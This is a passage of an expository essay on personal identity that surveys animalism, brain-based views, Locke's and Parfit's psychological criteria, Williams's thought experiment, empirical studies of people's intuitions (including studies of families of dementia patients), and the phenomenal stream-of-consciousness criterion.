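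Olson has also tried to explain away the first premise. In real life, anyone who has inherited your memories and character is the same organism as you, so it would be natural to mistake this evidence of identity for identity itself. Parfit replied that a defender of any bad criterion could say the same. In real life, anyone with your fingerprints is almost certainly you, but that does not support the theory that you last as long as your fingerprints do.

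### Does the animal go with its brain?

Other animalists accept that Brownson is Brown and reject the second premise. On their view, the operation cuts an animal down to its brain and then gives it new outer parts. *Animalism and Brains* argues that a human animal could survive losing everything except its whole brain. It does not discuss the harder case, in which only the cerebrum is kept, but Madden argues that the animal could survive that too.

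Madden's argument starts with the bacterium *E. coli*, which switches on the machinery for digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful. Even a single cell therefore keeps itself alive partly by detecting and responding to changes around it. In animals with nervous systems, perception, learning and memory do the same job on a larger scale, so Madden sees no reason to exclude them from an account of how an animal persists. A human animal persists through a cluster of causal connections between its earlier and later states, some bodily and some psychological. Madden thinks most of these connections run through the cerebrum in a healthy adult, so if surgeons separate the cerebrum from the rest of the body, the animal goes with the cerebrum. A foetus or a patient in a vegetative state can persist through bodily connections alone.

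Olson objects that the brain seems no more important to an animal's persistence than the liver, and that a human being can survive longer without a brain than without a liver. When a brain is removed, the body left behind may still be alive, and its breathing and circulation may never have stopped. If the animal went with its brain, its own life has carried on in that body without it. The body is then a different animal from the one that entered the operating theatre, and the existence of this new organism has to be explained.

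Madden compares that body to a cutting. A gardener who snips a shoot from a plant and roots it creates a new plant by detaching part of an old one. In the transplant, the small cerebrum is the parent plant and the large body is the cutting. The comparison shows that detachment can create an organism, but whether it does so here depends on the claim that the cerebrum carries more of the connections. Madden reaches that claim by counting each fact a person knows separately, while summing up the body's life as breathing, snoring and excreting. Madden's argument excludes the body's chemistry because the connections must hold between states of the whole animal. But temperature and blood pressure are also states of the whole animal, and counting every adjustment to them might give a different answer.

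The transplant case remains a serious objection to animalism, but Olson (2015), in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, points out that anyone who concludes that we are not animals must still say what we are instead.

### Three views about persons and brains

The simplest answer is that I am my brain. On this view, I began to exist when my brain formed, before birth and before it could support any thought. I would also still exist after my death if someone preserved my brain in formaldehyde.

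Parfit avoided this result. Late in life, he came to believe that we are not human animals. On his view, each of us is the part of a human animal that does the thinking, and is related to the brain roughly as an animal is related to its body. He had earlier proposed that a future person is me if he alone is psychologically continuous with me, and is so because he has enough of my brain. A future person who meets neither condition is not me, and in every other case there is no answer to whether he is me.

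Jeff McMahan believes that each of us is an embodied mind, which lasts as long as enough of the same brain can sustain consciousness. This is the clearest form of the brain criterion. Unlike Parfit's proposal, it doesn't require that any particular memories or traits continue.

| View | General anaesthesia | Severe dementia | Loss of a cerebral hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am my brain | I survive, because the organ is still there | I survive while the organ does, even if all thought has ended | I survive if what remains is still the same brain |
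| I am the thinking part, with Parfit's criterion | I survive, because my memories and intentions are still stored | There is no answer once psychological continuity has gone | I survive if the other hemisphere preserves enough of my psychology |
| I last while enough of my brain can sustain consciousness | I survive, because the capacity remains | I survive while I can still be conscious | I survive if the other hemisphere can sustain consciousness |

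The views differ most clearly on dementia. On McMahan's view, a woman who no longer knows her family but still feels pain and enjoys music has survived. If her psychological continuity has gone, Parfit's formula does not settle whether she has survived, even though her brain has been in the same head all along. McMahan's view is probably closer to what her visitors believe.

Olson (2015), in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, uses an imaginary machine to show that Parfit's formula also has a technical fault. The machine copies my mental states into someone else's brain and leaves mine untouched. The man who still has my brain is then not the only person psychologically continuous with my earlier self, so by the formula there is no answer to whether he is me. But the machine has done me no more harm than an MRI scan. A better formula would require only that nobody else has both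 the continuity and enough of my brain.

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. Many of these children later walk and talk, but they usually have lasting weakness on one side of the body and lose part of their field of vision. Olson knows of no psychological-continuity theorist who would deny that a person could survive the operation.

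The children's recovery shows that half a cerebrum can be enough for consciousness and conversation. It is weaker evidence about a healthy adult who suddenly lost one half, because a young brain adapts more easily and disease has often damaged the removed hemisphere long before the operation. None of the three views implies that these children ceased to exist during surgery, and a theory that did would be very hard to believe.

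Anaesthesia causes trouble for Parfit's claim that the thinking part is not the brain itself. If the thinking part would cease to exist in formaldehyde and the brain would not, then my head now contains two things made of exactly the same matter. Olson asks why we should stop at two. There might also be a "waking brain" that ceases to exist whenever I fall asleep, or a "sober brain" that a few drinks would destroy. Each would have the same neurons and presumably the same thoughts, so I could not tell which of them I was. Olson suggests that Parfit might do better to accept that we are ordinary brains and could be preserved in formaldehyde.

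### A living brain in a vat

Suppose the surgeons stop halfway through the transplant, with Brown's brain alive in a vat. Many philosophers assume that the brain could still support thoughts like those he had before. Olson calls this far from obvious but grants it for the sake of argument. If the brain can do this, the vat contains a thinking, self-conscious being, which Mark Johnston calls a remnant person.

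Johnston asks where this person came from. According to most animalists, Brown is the organism with the empty head, so the remnant person is someone else. Either she was there before the operation, in which case two people were inside Brown's skin, or the surgeons created her by cutting tissue away from a brain. The latter would make sense if the tissue had been suppressing thought, as a tumour might in a foetus, but Brown's skull and torso were helping to keep his brain alive. Olson adds that putting the brain into Robinson's head would then have to destroy the remnant person, and that it would be strange for someone to be destroyed by being given the parts she lacks.

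People who think we are brains, or the thinking parts of animals, can easily say who the remnant person is. He is Brown, who was in his original head, is now in the vat and will soon be in another head.

Animalists have no answer as simple as this. Madden once proposed that the empty-headed organism thinks by means of its detached brain. The thinker in the vat believes that he was born in a certain village and is tall enough to reach the light, which is true of the organism and false of the brain. But Madden concedes that a brain left in the vat long enough would form so many new beliefs about its own situation that the thinker's beliefs would come to be about the brain, and there would again be a remnant person. Animalists could also say that the particles in the vat don't compose anything, as van Inwagen's theory implies if a detached brain is not an organism. Then there would be no brain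 to be a person. Olson calls such proposals "a bit wild" and wishes he had a better one.

His main reply is that constitution theorists, including Johnston, have nearly the same problem. They say that Brown's brain would constitute a person in the vat but does not constitute one in his head, since otherwise there would be a small person inside the large one. They too must explain how cutting away helpful tissue could make the brain constitute a person. The remnant person is therefore a good reason to prefer the brain view to animalism, but not a good reason to prefer the constitution view to animalism.

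### Two people and one organism

The other argument relies on a real case, the dicephalic twins Abigail and Brittany Hensel, who have two heads and, below the neck, what looks like one body. Each has her own brain, speaks for herself, controls one arm and holds her own driving licence. They have two hearts, but they share one circulation, and their organs mostly work together as they would in a single animal.

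1. The Hensel twins are two people of the same kind as the rest of us.
2. There is only one animal there.
3. So we are not animals.

If people are brains or the thinking parts of animals, there are two people because there are two brains. Madden considers several ways an animalist might resist the argument.

Conjoined twins with two heads and one body are a problem for the view that people are animals, because they seem to be two people but one animal. One reply is that the twins are a single thinker with a divided mind, which is hard to believe for anyone who has heard two such sisters talk to each other. Another is that the twins are two people but, unlike the rest of us, are not animals. "Person" would then apply to two different kinds of thing, as "jade" applies to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. But if the twins are brains or heads, it is hard to see why everyone else should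 be something larger.

Madden prefers to say that there are two animals, because an animal with a nervous system senses and moves as a unit, and the twins have two nervous systems that do this. Biologists who define an organism by its metabolism or immune system would count one, but they are treating animals like plants or bacteria. Two countries can remain separate after abolishing the border controls between them if each keeps its own government. Similarly, Madden suggests, the twins could be two animals that together make up a third organism, which is not an animal and does not think.

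This reply is stronger than it may seem, because calling the twins one animal is a judgement about how to count unusual bodies, and their bodies are what is in dispute. But the reply gives the nervous system a special role in deciding what an animal is, so an animalist who gives it comes somewhat closer to the brain view.

### Which part does the thinking?

The brain view has its own difficulty. If we are really the smaller part whenever that part could talk or think without the rest, it is hard to know where to stop. A surviving head could talk, so perhaps we are heads. But a brain without its skull might still think, and so might a cerebrum without its brainstem. After a hemispherectomy, a person can still think with one hemisphere.

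These cases don't show what anyone is now. A man can survive losing both legs, but it doesn't follow that he never had legs. Similarly, I might survive as a cerebrum without being one today. But then a whole person could shrink until he was exactly the size of something that was once only a part of him, which raises the puzzle of Dion and Theon again.

Parfit chose the smaller part for a different reason. He held that animals think by having a part that thinks, just as they digest by having a stomach that digests. He took us to be the part that thinks directly, rather than the animal that thinks only by having that part. To the objection that we would then be a few inches tall, he replied that we already speak loosely about such things, as when someone says "I was splashed with mud" although the mud is only on their trousers.

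Olson thinks this reasoning needs the principle that a true thinker is made up of all and only the things directly involved in its thinking. He calls this thinking-subject minimalism. Feet are not involved, so nothing with feet can be a true thinker. But thought stops without oxygen, so the heart and lungs are involved in some way, and it is unclear why their contribution is indirect while a neuron's is direct. If the principle holds for thinking, it ought to hold for walking too. Each of us would then contain a walking part, perhaps with feet but no toenails, and only that part would ever really walk.

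The principle may not even show that the self is the brain. Different neurons are active when someone imagines a face and when she tries to remember a name. By the same reasoning, the part that imagines is not the part that remembers, and the head contains many specialized parts, none of which has the range of abilities that Locke's definition of a person requires.

Madden offers a reason to identify the thinker with the whole animal rather than a part of it. A car without its passenger door could still drive, but an ordinary car doesn't contain a second, smaller car consisting of everything but that door, because the engine's function is to move the whole vehicle. Likewise, nervous systems evolved because they helped whole animals find food and avoid danger. If the thinker is whatever a nervous system has the function of coordinating, then the thinker is the animal, which uses its brain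 to think. A brain theorist can reply that evolutionary history explains why we have brains but not what is conscious now. This reply has some force, but the brain theorist still has to say where the conscious part ends.

This objection is weaker against McMahan's condition for survival than against the claim that I am a brain. Someone who holds that a person lasts only while enough of her brain can sustain consciousness need not think that she is the size of a brain. But it is still hard to say what this person is if she is neither the brain nor the animal.

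### The same brain without the same matter

The brain may seem to have a special claim to be the self because it appears to escape the turnover that affects the rest of the body. A brain theorist can point out that a woman of 70, despite having replaced her blood cells, still has most of the cortical neurons she had as a child.

A long-lived neuron replaces most of its proteins within weeks and keeps little of its original matter except its DNA. If a brain had to keep the same matter to remain the same brain, no one would have the same brain for a year. The Growing Argument applies to brains as well as to bodies, so anyone who identifies the self with the brain needs an answer to it, such as Locke's account of the oak. The brain continues as an organised, living structure that rebuilds itself from new materials.

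The age of the brain's cells cannot explain its importance either. The core of the eye's lens is as old as the neurons of the cortex and keeps its original matter far better, but nobody thinks that a person goes wherever her lenses go. People believe that Brown goes with his brain because his memories, character and consciousness seem to depend on it.

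## The self as psychological continuity

If Brown goes with his brain only because his memories and character depend on it, then perhaps his persistence consists in those memories and that character. The idea goes back to a chapter that John Locke added to the second edition of his *Essay*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some issues in Locke's Philosophy of Mind* calls the chapter's theory of personal identity revolutionary.

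### Locke's prince and cobbler

In *An essay concerning human understanding*, Locke says that consciousness, which he thinks accompanies every thought and sensation, lets a person think of themselves as the same thing at different times. He concludes that someone who is conscious of a past action in the same way as a present one is the person who did it. He says that if he were as conscious of having seen Noah's flood as of having seen the Thames overflow last winter, he could not doubt that he had seen both.

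Locke imagines that the soul of a prince, with its consciousness of the prince's past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. He thinks everyone can see that this being is the same person as the prince, and accountable only for what the prince did. But he is the same man as the cobbler, because "man" is our word for a kind of animal, and the neighbours would take him for the cobbler. Locke also imagines one body with two consciousnesses that share no memories, one active by day and the other by night. He counts them as two persons, as distinct as Socrates and Plato.

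The soul matters less in the story of the prince than it seems to. Locke had met a man who was convinced that his soul had once belonged to Socrates. Locke says that even if this were true, the man would not be the same person as Socrates, because he was conscious of nothing Socrates had thought or done.

Locke cared about personal identity partly because of punishment. He calls "person" a forensic term, one we use to assign actions and their merit to someone. Courts punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he has forgotten it, but Locke thinks this is only because the man can't prove he has forgotten. Locke thinks it reasonable that on the Day of Judgement, when God knows what each of us is conscious of, nobody will have to answer for an act he knows nothing about.

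In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) understands the reluctance to punish people for crimes they can't remember. But he thinks persistence clearly doesn't require remembering one's past acts, because if it did, no one could forget anything they had done. He could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, but he had certainly put it on.

### The memory criterion

A more lenient version requires only one remembered experience. Philosophers call it the memory criterion and often attribute it to Locke, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it uncertain that he held it:

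A person *x* at one time and a person *y* at another are the same person if and only if *x* can remember an experience *y* has at the second time, or *y* can remember one *x* has at the first.

Thomas Reid's story of the brave officer, published in 1785, shows that this can't be right. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be an officer, who captures an enemy standard in his first campaign, and late in life he becomes a general. When he took the standard he still remembered the flogging. The general remembers taking the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. The memory criterion then implies three things:

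1. The officer is the boy.
2. The general is the officer.
3. The general is not the boy.

Identity is transitive, so the first two statements imply that the general is the boy, which the third denies. *One—But Not the Same* adds that anyone who tells the story with a single "he" has already described one individual throughout, whether or not they would call the general the "same person" as the boy.

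Locke accepted that someone who had permanently forgotten part of his past might be the same man but a different person. This makes the third statement easier to believe, but it doesn't remove the contradiction, because all three are about persons.

The usual solution is to count chains of memory as well as direct memories. The general remembers some of the officer's experiences, and the officer remembered some of the boy's, so a chain runs from the general back to the boy. Most adults are linked to their childhood in this way, because on most days they remember something of the day before. Two chains joined end to end form a longer chain, so the new relation is transitive and the contradiction disappears.

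Chains of memory don't solve the problem of dreamless sleep. You had no experiences then that you could remember now, and you couldn't recall anything while you slept. The memory criterion therefore implies that the person in your bed at three this morning was someone else. Locke accepted something close to this. He wrote that if Socrates asleep has thoughts that Socrates awake is never conscious of, they are not the same person, and punishing one for the other's thoughts would be as unjust as punishing a man for what his twin did. Few people would say that they stop existing during dreamless sleep.

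### Butler's charge of circularity

Joseph Butler thought Locke had made a "wonderful mistake". He argued that consciousness of one's own identity presupposes that identity and so cannot constitute it, just as knowing a truth cannot make it true. Klein and Nichols (2012) point out that Butler and Reid still treated memory as the critical evidence that one existed in the past.

The case of Charlie, who wakes with apparent memories of Guy Fawkes's life, shows why the circularity objection is serious. If seeming to remember were enough, Charlie would be Fawkes. A defender of the memory criterion will want to say that Charlie doesn't really remember the Gunpowder Plot. But if the reason is that he wasn't there, we must already know whether he is Fawkes, which is what the criterion was supposed to tell us. Locke saw that a mind might seem to remember doing what someone else had done. He found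 nothing in the nature of thinking things to rule this out, and trusted that God was too good to let anyone suffer for such an error.

Sydney Shoemaker and others answered Butler with the concept of quasi-memory, which is like memory but doesn't require the experience to have been one's own. In Parfit's version, I have an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if

- I seem to remember having it,
- someone did have it, and
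- my apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience.

Parfit illustrates this with a woman called Jane, who lets surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. Afterwards, she seems to remember seeing lightning strike a bell tower and the funnel of a tugboat across the water in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul has, and he kept the newspaper that reported the lightning. Jane should conclude that she is quasi-remembering how it looked to him. She may still seem to remember *herself* seeing it, but she can reject that part as false, as she would if she seemed to remember shaving her beard.

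Parfit requires a great many quasi-memories, overlapping like the strands of a rope, so Jane does not become Paul by quasi-remembering a few of his experiences in Venice. A quasi-memory does not presuppose that the person who has it also had the original experience, so a theory can use quasi-memories to explain identity without circularity. The causal condition also rules out Charlie's apparent memories as quasi-memories, at least if Fawkes's experiences did not cause them.

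Butler may have meant instead that memory makes each of us directly aware of a lasting subject, distinct from the body and its experiences. Quasi-memory doesn't refute that. But in Kant's series of souls, the last soul would have the same sense of having lasted, mistakenly.

### More than memory

Psychological theorists account for sleep by considering everything in the mind that lasts, not only remembered experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a future being as psychologically connected with you as you are now if she is in her mental states largely because of the states you are in now, and the causal link is of the right sort. You hold most of your beliefs this morning because you already held them while you were asleep last night, so you are psychologically connected with the sleeper who was in your bed.

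The broader definition also handles amnesia better. Parfit notes that most people with amnesia lose the memories of their own past but still know other facts and can speak or swim. In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues describe research on patients who could not recall a single episode from their lives but still knew what their own personalities were like. The memory criterion implies that such a patient can't be the person who existed before the illness, but the broader definition allows that she is, because so much else in her mind has continued.

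### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit distinguishes two relations, and the difference between them has shaped most later work.

- **Psychological connectedness** is the holding of direct psychological connections, such as those between an experience and a memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief. There may be one of these or thousands, so connectedness comes in degrees.
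- **Strong connectedness** holds when there are enough direct connections. Parfit thinks no exact number would be plausible, but says there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.
- **Psychological continuity** is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 30-year-old woman has 10,000 of these connections and that 1 per cent of those remaining lapse each month. After *n* months the fraction left is 0.99ⁿ. Since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998, fewer than half are left after 69 months, a little under six years. When she is 70, after 480 months, the fraction is 0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.008, so about 80 connections remain.

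Her psychological continuity, however, is unbroken. If she has 10,000 connections, losing 1 per cent a month means losing only about three a day. If she forms new memories, beliefs and intentions as fast as she loses old ones, about 9,997 connections link each day with the next, far more than the half that Parfit requires.

The new connections are essential. If she lost the old ones at this rate and formed none, after 69 months fewer than 5,000 would link one day with the next, and she would fall below Parfit's mark without any sudden change. Something like this may happen in severe dementia.

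A criterion of identity has to use continuity rather than strong connectedness, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. If strong connectedness were the criterion, the woman would be the same person from each day to the next and so, by transitivity, the same person at 70 as at 30. But she would also not be the same person, because at 70 she is not strongly connected with herself at 30. The brave officer case raises the same problem with two links instead of thousands.

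Continuity avoids the contradiction because it does not depend on how much has changed. The woman of 70 is as continuous with herself at 30 as with herself last week. Parfit thinks connectedness is the more important relation, both in theory and in practice. If he is right, the woman at 30 may have less reason to care about her old age than about next year, although she will be the same person in both.

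Some experiments suggest that people do think this way. In work described by Tierney and colleagues, Bartels and Urminsky told some participants that a person's core identity changes greatly around college graduation, and told others that it hardly changes. Those told that it changes greatly were more likely than the others to choose a small reward soon over a larger one later. Tierney and colleagues asked 182 people to imagine that they had cheated in an exam. People who had read that identity changes greatly thought they deserved less punishment than the others did if the cheating had happened a year earlier, but not if it had happened a week earlier.

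It is doubtful whether these studies measured connectedness in Parfit's sense. To check that the reading had the intended effect, the researchers asked people to what extent they would be "completely different" or "exactly the same" in the future. The question was about resemblance, whereas Parfit's connections are causal. A woman who changes her mind because of an argument she remembers well becomes less like her earlier self but remains closely connected to it.

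### What kind of cause

Parfit's psychological criterion says that X today is the same person as Y in the past if and only if X is psychologically continuous with Y, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched, as it would if two later people were both continuous with Y. He gives three versions, which differ over the cause:

| Version | Cause the continuity must have |
|---|---|
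| Narrow | The normal one |
| Wide | Any reliable one |
| Widest | Any at all |

To show why the cause might matter, Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. A companion later tells him what he shouted just before the accident. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people never remember the last moments before such a blow, so his impression comes only from what his companion told him. On the narrow version, this isn't memory. Similarly, a character counts as continuous if it changes with age or experience, but not if someone radically alters it by tampering with the brain against the person's wishes.

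The normal cause of memory includes the continued existence of the brain, so the narrow version has the same implications as the brain criterion in most cases. It is stricter, however, because it requires the person's psychology to continue as well as the brain. On the wider versions, a person can survive without their original brain, so a copy made from a recording of someone's brain could be that person, which the narrow version rules out.

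Parfit thinks we need not choose between them. He compares the question to whether a blind man with artificial eyes would really see. Suppose the eyes sent reliable signals along his optic nerve and gave him the same visual experiences as before. Someone might insist that this was not seeing, because it lacked the normal cause, but it would be just as good as seeing. The comparison is persuasive in showing that an unusual cause can be as good as the normal one, but it leaves open whether the person has survived.

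### Williams's two descriptions

Bernard Williams's paper "The Self and the Future" (1970) makes trouble for all these theories by describing one experiment in two ways.

In the first description, a procedure will transfer A's memories and character to B's body and B's to A's. Afterwards the experimenters will torture one of the two resulting people, and they ask A beforehand to choose which on purely selfish grounds. Suppose A chooses the person who will have A's present body. If the experimenters comply, the person with B's body will remember making this choice and be relieved that it worked. If they instead torture the person with B's body, he will remember having asked them not to do this to him. A and B seem to have swapped bodies, and Williams says the results suggest that it would be rational to identify oneself with one's memories rather than one's body.

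In the second description, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that before the torture you will lose all your memories and acquire false ones. Williams thinks that fear is still the proper reaction, because you know that you will be mentally deranged and then feel the pain.

What happens to you in the second description is what happens to A in the first, with B left out. Williams connects the two by a series of cases. In each of them, the experimenters finish by torturing the person with A's body:

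1. A loses his memory.
2. He also undergoes changes of character.
3. He acquires invented memories as well.
4. The new memories and character match those of a real person, B.
5. The experimenters copy them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
6. They also put A's memories and character into B.

A has reason to fear the torture in the first case, but he seemed to have nothing to fear in the sixth, the supposed body swap. It is hard to say where between them the fear should stop. The last step affects only B's body, which seems irrelevant to whether A will feel pain in his own. Williams found the reaction that A should fear the torture stronger, and took the argument to favour bodily continuity.

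A psychological theorist can reply that the second description assumes the person tortured will be *you*, which is the point in dispute. If you accept that assumption, you should be afraid. But the reply doesn't identify the step at which A ceases to exist. Parfit would say that in some cases like these there is no answer to whether the person survives. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If no rule of the old club covers this, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even for someone who knows everything that happened. Most people find it much harder to believe that "Will I feel the pain?" could lack an answer.

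### Testing the intuitions

Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity* (2010), tested whether people without philosophical training share these reactions. One of their studies repeated earlier work by Blok, Newman and Rips, which used a hypothetical case where surgeons transplant a man's brain into another body. In one version the brain keeps its memories, and in the other it loses them. Participants rated from 0 to 9 whether the patient was still the same man. The average rating was 5.95 when the memories survived and 4.09 when they did not.

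Tierney and colleagues report that over 70 per cent of participants, when asked open questions, mentioned memory, personality or another psychological factor as necessary for a future person to be them. Over 80 per cent rejected the statement that a future person could be them without having any of their memories.

Nichols and Bruno then adapted Williams's second description. They asked people to imagine an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, followed by a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain". Williams had suspected that the reactions differ because he told one story about A and B and the other about "you". But Nichols and Bruno found the same pattern when they told both stories in the third person, or both in the first.

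These results seem to confirm that people hold incompatible views, but the evidence that they hold one of these views is weak. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* points out that the midpoint of the scale was 4.5, so an average of 4.09 is close to undecided. When Nichols and Bruno asked directly which kind of continuity mattered most, the majority who chose psychological continuity was too small to distinguish from an even split.

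The same paper reports a larger test with eight versions of the stories. The researchers varied whether the story described a transplant or a brain wipe, whether the procedure succeeded, and whether painful injections followed. They asked "Do you survive the procedure?" or, in the versions with injections, "will you feel the pain?" They recruited 1,517 people online and excluded 784 who did not answer or failed a comprehension check. Most of the remaining 733 said yes in every version, even when their memories were lost. In the transplant stories without injections, significantly more people said yes if their memories survived.

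The researchers conclude that people are consistent but have a very undemanding idea of survival. People may believe in a soul that doesn't need a particular mind or body. A more mundane possibility is that, in a story about doctors, they might take "Do you survive the procedure?" to mean "Does the patient come out of it alive?", and someone can answer yes to that without having any view about identity.

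Anxiety about pain seems to depend little on expected changes of character. Tierney and colleagues gave 132 people the passages about great or small changes of identity and asked how anxious they would be about a root canal operation in a week or a year. People were more anxious about the nearer operation, but which passage they had read made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that when people imagine a future pain, they picture feeling it without considering what they will be like by then. If so, Williams's second reaction may be evidence about how imagination works rather than about who will be in pain.

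### Families of people with dementia

Neurodegenerative diseases cause real psychological changes, and different diseases damage different abilities. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) noted that earlier studies had shown that memory loss affects judgements of identity but had not compared memory with other mental traits. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) made this comparison by questioning 248 volunteers from online support groups for patients' families and friends. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. About three-quarters of the volunteers described a spouse or partner.

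They rated the patient's symptoms and how much each of 30 traits had changed, 15 of them closely related to morality and 15 not. They also answered four questions about identity, including how much the patient seemed "still the same person underneath", on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The severity of the illness doesn't explain these differences, because the three groups had similar difficulty with daily life.

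Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to estimate how much each kind of change affected whether the patient seemed to have lost their identity, holding the other changes constant. Moral change was by far the best predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Loss of language had a weaker effect, at 0.15, and memory loss, depression and changes in the other personality traits had no measurable effect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, Strohminger says that a patient's identity can seem intact despite many other changes, but that damage to moral faculties can make the patient unrecognisable.

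The study relied on relatives' recollections of what the patient used to be like, an average of eight years after the first symptoms. It also can't show that moral change caused the other judgements, because a wife who already feels that her husband has become a stranger may remember him as kinder than he was.

### Similarity or identity

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Starmans and Bloom object that many experiments in this field do not distinguish identity from similarity, and so do not support conclusions about what people think makes someone the same person over time. De Freitas and several colleagues (2018) reply that the simplest interpretation of the findings is that people take moral goodness to define the person, so that eliminating it eliminates the person.

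Some researchers, including Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), have said explicitly that they mean numerical identity. But the question is what the participants mean, and Urminsky and Bartels think most people do not usually have only numerical identity in mind when they think about someone changing over time.

Starmans and Bloom have the better case about the study of families. A wife can answer 3 out of 5 when asked whether her husband is the same person underneath, but she can't think that he is three-fifths numerically identical to the man she married. She joined a support group because her husband is ill, not because another man has replaced him. Tierney and colleagues report a similar observation by the philosopher David Shoemaker, that when a brain injury radically changes a woman's mind, other people still treat her as the owner of her car, her husband's wife and her parents'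 daughter.

A better experiment would ask a question that is hard to answer by thinking about resemblance. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* comes closer in a follow-up study, where some versions of the stories gave the patient who wakes up a separate name and the researchers asked participants whether they were that patient. Of the 392 people who read these versions, 62.5 per cent said yes, although some of the stories involved the loss of every memory and personality trait. This is evidence against the claim that most people think psychological continuity is necessary for identity, though over a third of participants disagreed, and the researchers had again excluded more than half of those they recruited.

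These studies cannot establish what persistence consists in. But psychological theorists often support their view by saying that everyone can see that the prince has moved to the cobbler's body, and the experiments suggest that some people do not share this intuition.

### Does changing matter favour psychology?

A woman can remember her childhood after nearly all the matter that was in her body then has gone. Because her memories have stayed, this may suggest that she has lasted because of them. Locke appealed to the body to argue that a person can survive a change of substance. He says that a man's hand is part of himself while he feels its heat or cold. If someone cuts it off, it is no longer part of him, but nobody doubts that he is the same person.

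A person's survival through the replacement of their body's matter is no reason to prefer the psychological criterion to the biological one, which also allows a person's matter to change. Locke even used an animal's identity over time as a model for how a person might persist.

A mind's parts are no more permanent than a body's. By the time the woman of 30 in the example is 70, more than 99 per cent of her original psychological connections have lapsed. Her psychology continues because new memories and beliefs join the old ones before too many have gone, much as her liver continues because new cells join the old. A psychological theorist who accepts that kind of continuity in a mind can't object to it in an organism.

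To choose between the two criteria, we need cases in which a person's life and psychology do not continue together. The prince and the cobbler are one imaginary case. A real one may be a woman in the last stage of dementia, whose body keeps replacing its atoms whether or not she still exists.

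## The self as a stream of consciousness

People who imagine losing all their memories before a painful operation still expect to feel the pain. Perhaps this is because they imagine staying awake, with each moment of experience running into the next until the pain begins. The philosophers Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne argued in 2005 that this continuity of experience is enough for a person to survive, whatever happens to her memories and character.

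### Experience without memories, and memories without experience

A stream of consciousness is the series of experiences someone has while awake or dreaming, such as sounds, aches and passing thoughts. Memories and character traits, by contrast, last even when the person is experiencing nothing. For example, a woman in dreamless sleep still knows French and is still generous.

Dainton argues in *The Phenomenal Self* that we can easily imagine surviving the most dramatic psychological changes as long as our streams of consciousness continue. Suppose that while you listen to a long note on a cello, a machine replaces all your memories, then your beliefs, tastes and temperament, but you hear the note without interruption. Whoever hears the end of the note will know nothing of your past, yet it is hard to believe that you stopped existing halfway through and someone else took over the listening.

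In the reverse case, you keep your memories and character and go on talking and acting as before, but you permanently lose the ability to have any experience. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. Dainton and Bayne suspect that many people would dread this in much the same way as death.

Giuliano Torrengo and Valerio Buonomo also argue that a person goes wherever their stream of consciousness goes. Conscious Entities' *Time travel consciousness* (2017) describes their imaginary machine, which transfers one person's stream to another person but leaves the psychology behind. But if a stream is something a brain does, moving it to another brain is like moving a walk to another pair of legs. Even if the second pair started just as the first stopped, it would be a new walk. The cello case is better evidence because it doesn't require a stream to move.

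### The phenomenal criterion

In its simplest form, the phenomenal criterion says:

A person *x* at one time and a person *y* at a later time are the same person if and only if an unbroken stream of consciousness runs from *x*'s experiences to *y*'s.

The stream can be very simple. Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, quotes Dainton and Bayne as saying that a few basic bodily feelings would be enough. On this view, a woman with severe dementia can still exist after losing Parfit's psychological continuity. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, argues that a subject of experience is not necessarily a person, so she might continue to exist but not as the same person.

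Duncan supports the criterion with an argument that does not begin from imaginary cases:

1. When I think that 2 + 2 = 4, I can be certain that I am the one thinking it.
2. The thought takes time, at least a few milliseconds.
3. So I can be certain that I have lasted from its beginning to its end.
4. The same is true of the next few milliseconds, and so on. Since identity is transitive, I last as long as my experience continues without interruption.

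If continuous experience is enough for survival, you can survive losing anything your experience can continue without. Duncan imagines aliens who destroy all of your body except your cerebrum while you are thinking that 2 + 2 = 4. You finish the thought, so you have survived, but a cerebrum is not an animal. An animalist who agrees with Madden that a human animal can shrink to its cerebrum could accept all of this.

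The third step is less secure than it looks. When I reach "4", I know that I was there for "2 + 2" only from a trace left by the earlier part of the thought, and the last soul in Kant's series would have the same trace. Duncan replies that with so short a thought, there is no difference between thinking it and seeming to think it. That is plausible about what I am thinking now, but less plausible about whether I was the one thinking a moment ago.

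Van Inwagen objects that the criterion is circular, because we must first find out whether a situation contains one continuing thinker before we can tell whether it contains one continuous consciousness. To answer him, a phenomenal theorist must explain what joins experiences together without mentioning whose they are.

### How one moment joins the next

Someone listening to a tune hears each note give way to the next. This requires more than one experience following another, because if a man heard a C and a woman heard a D a second later, neither would hear the C give way to the D. William James called the short stretch of time we seem to experience all at once the specious present.

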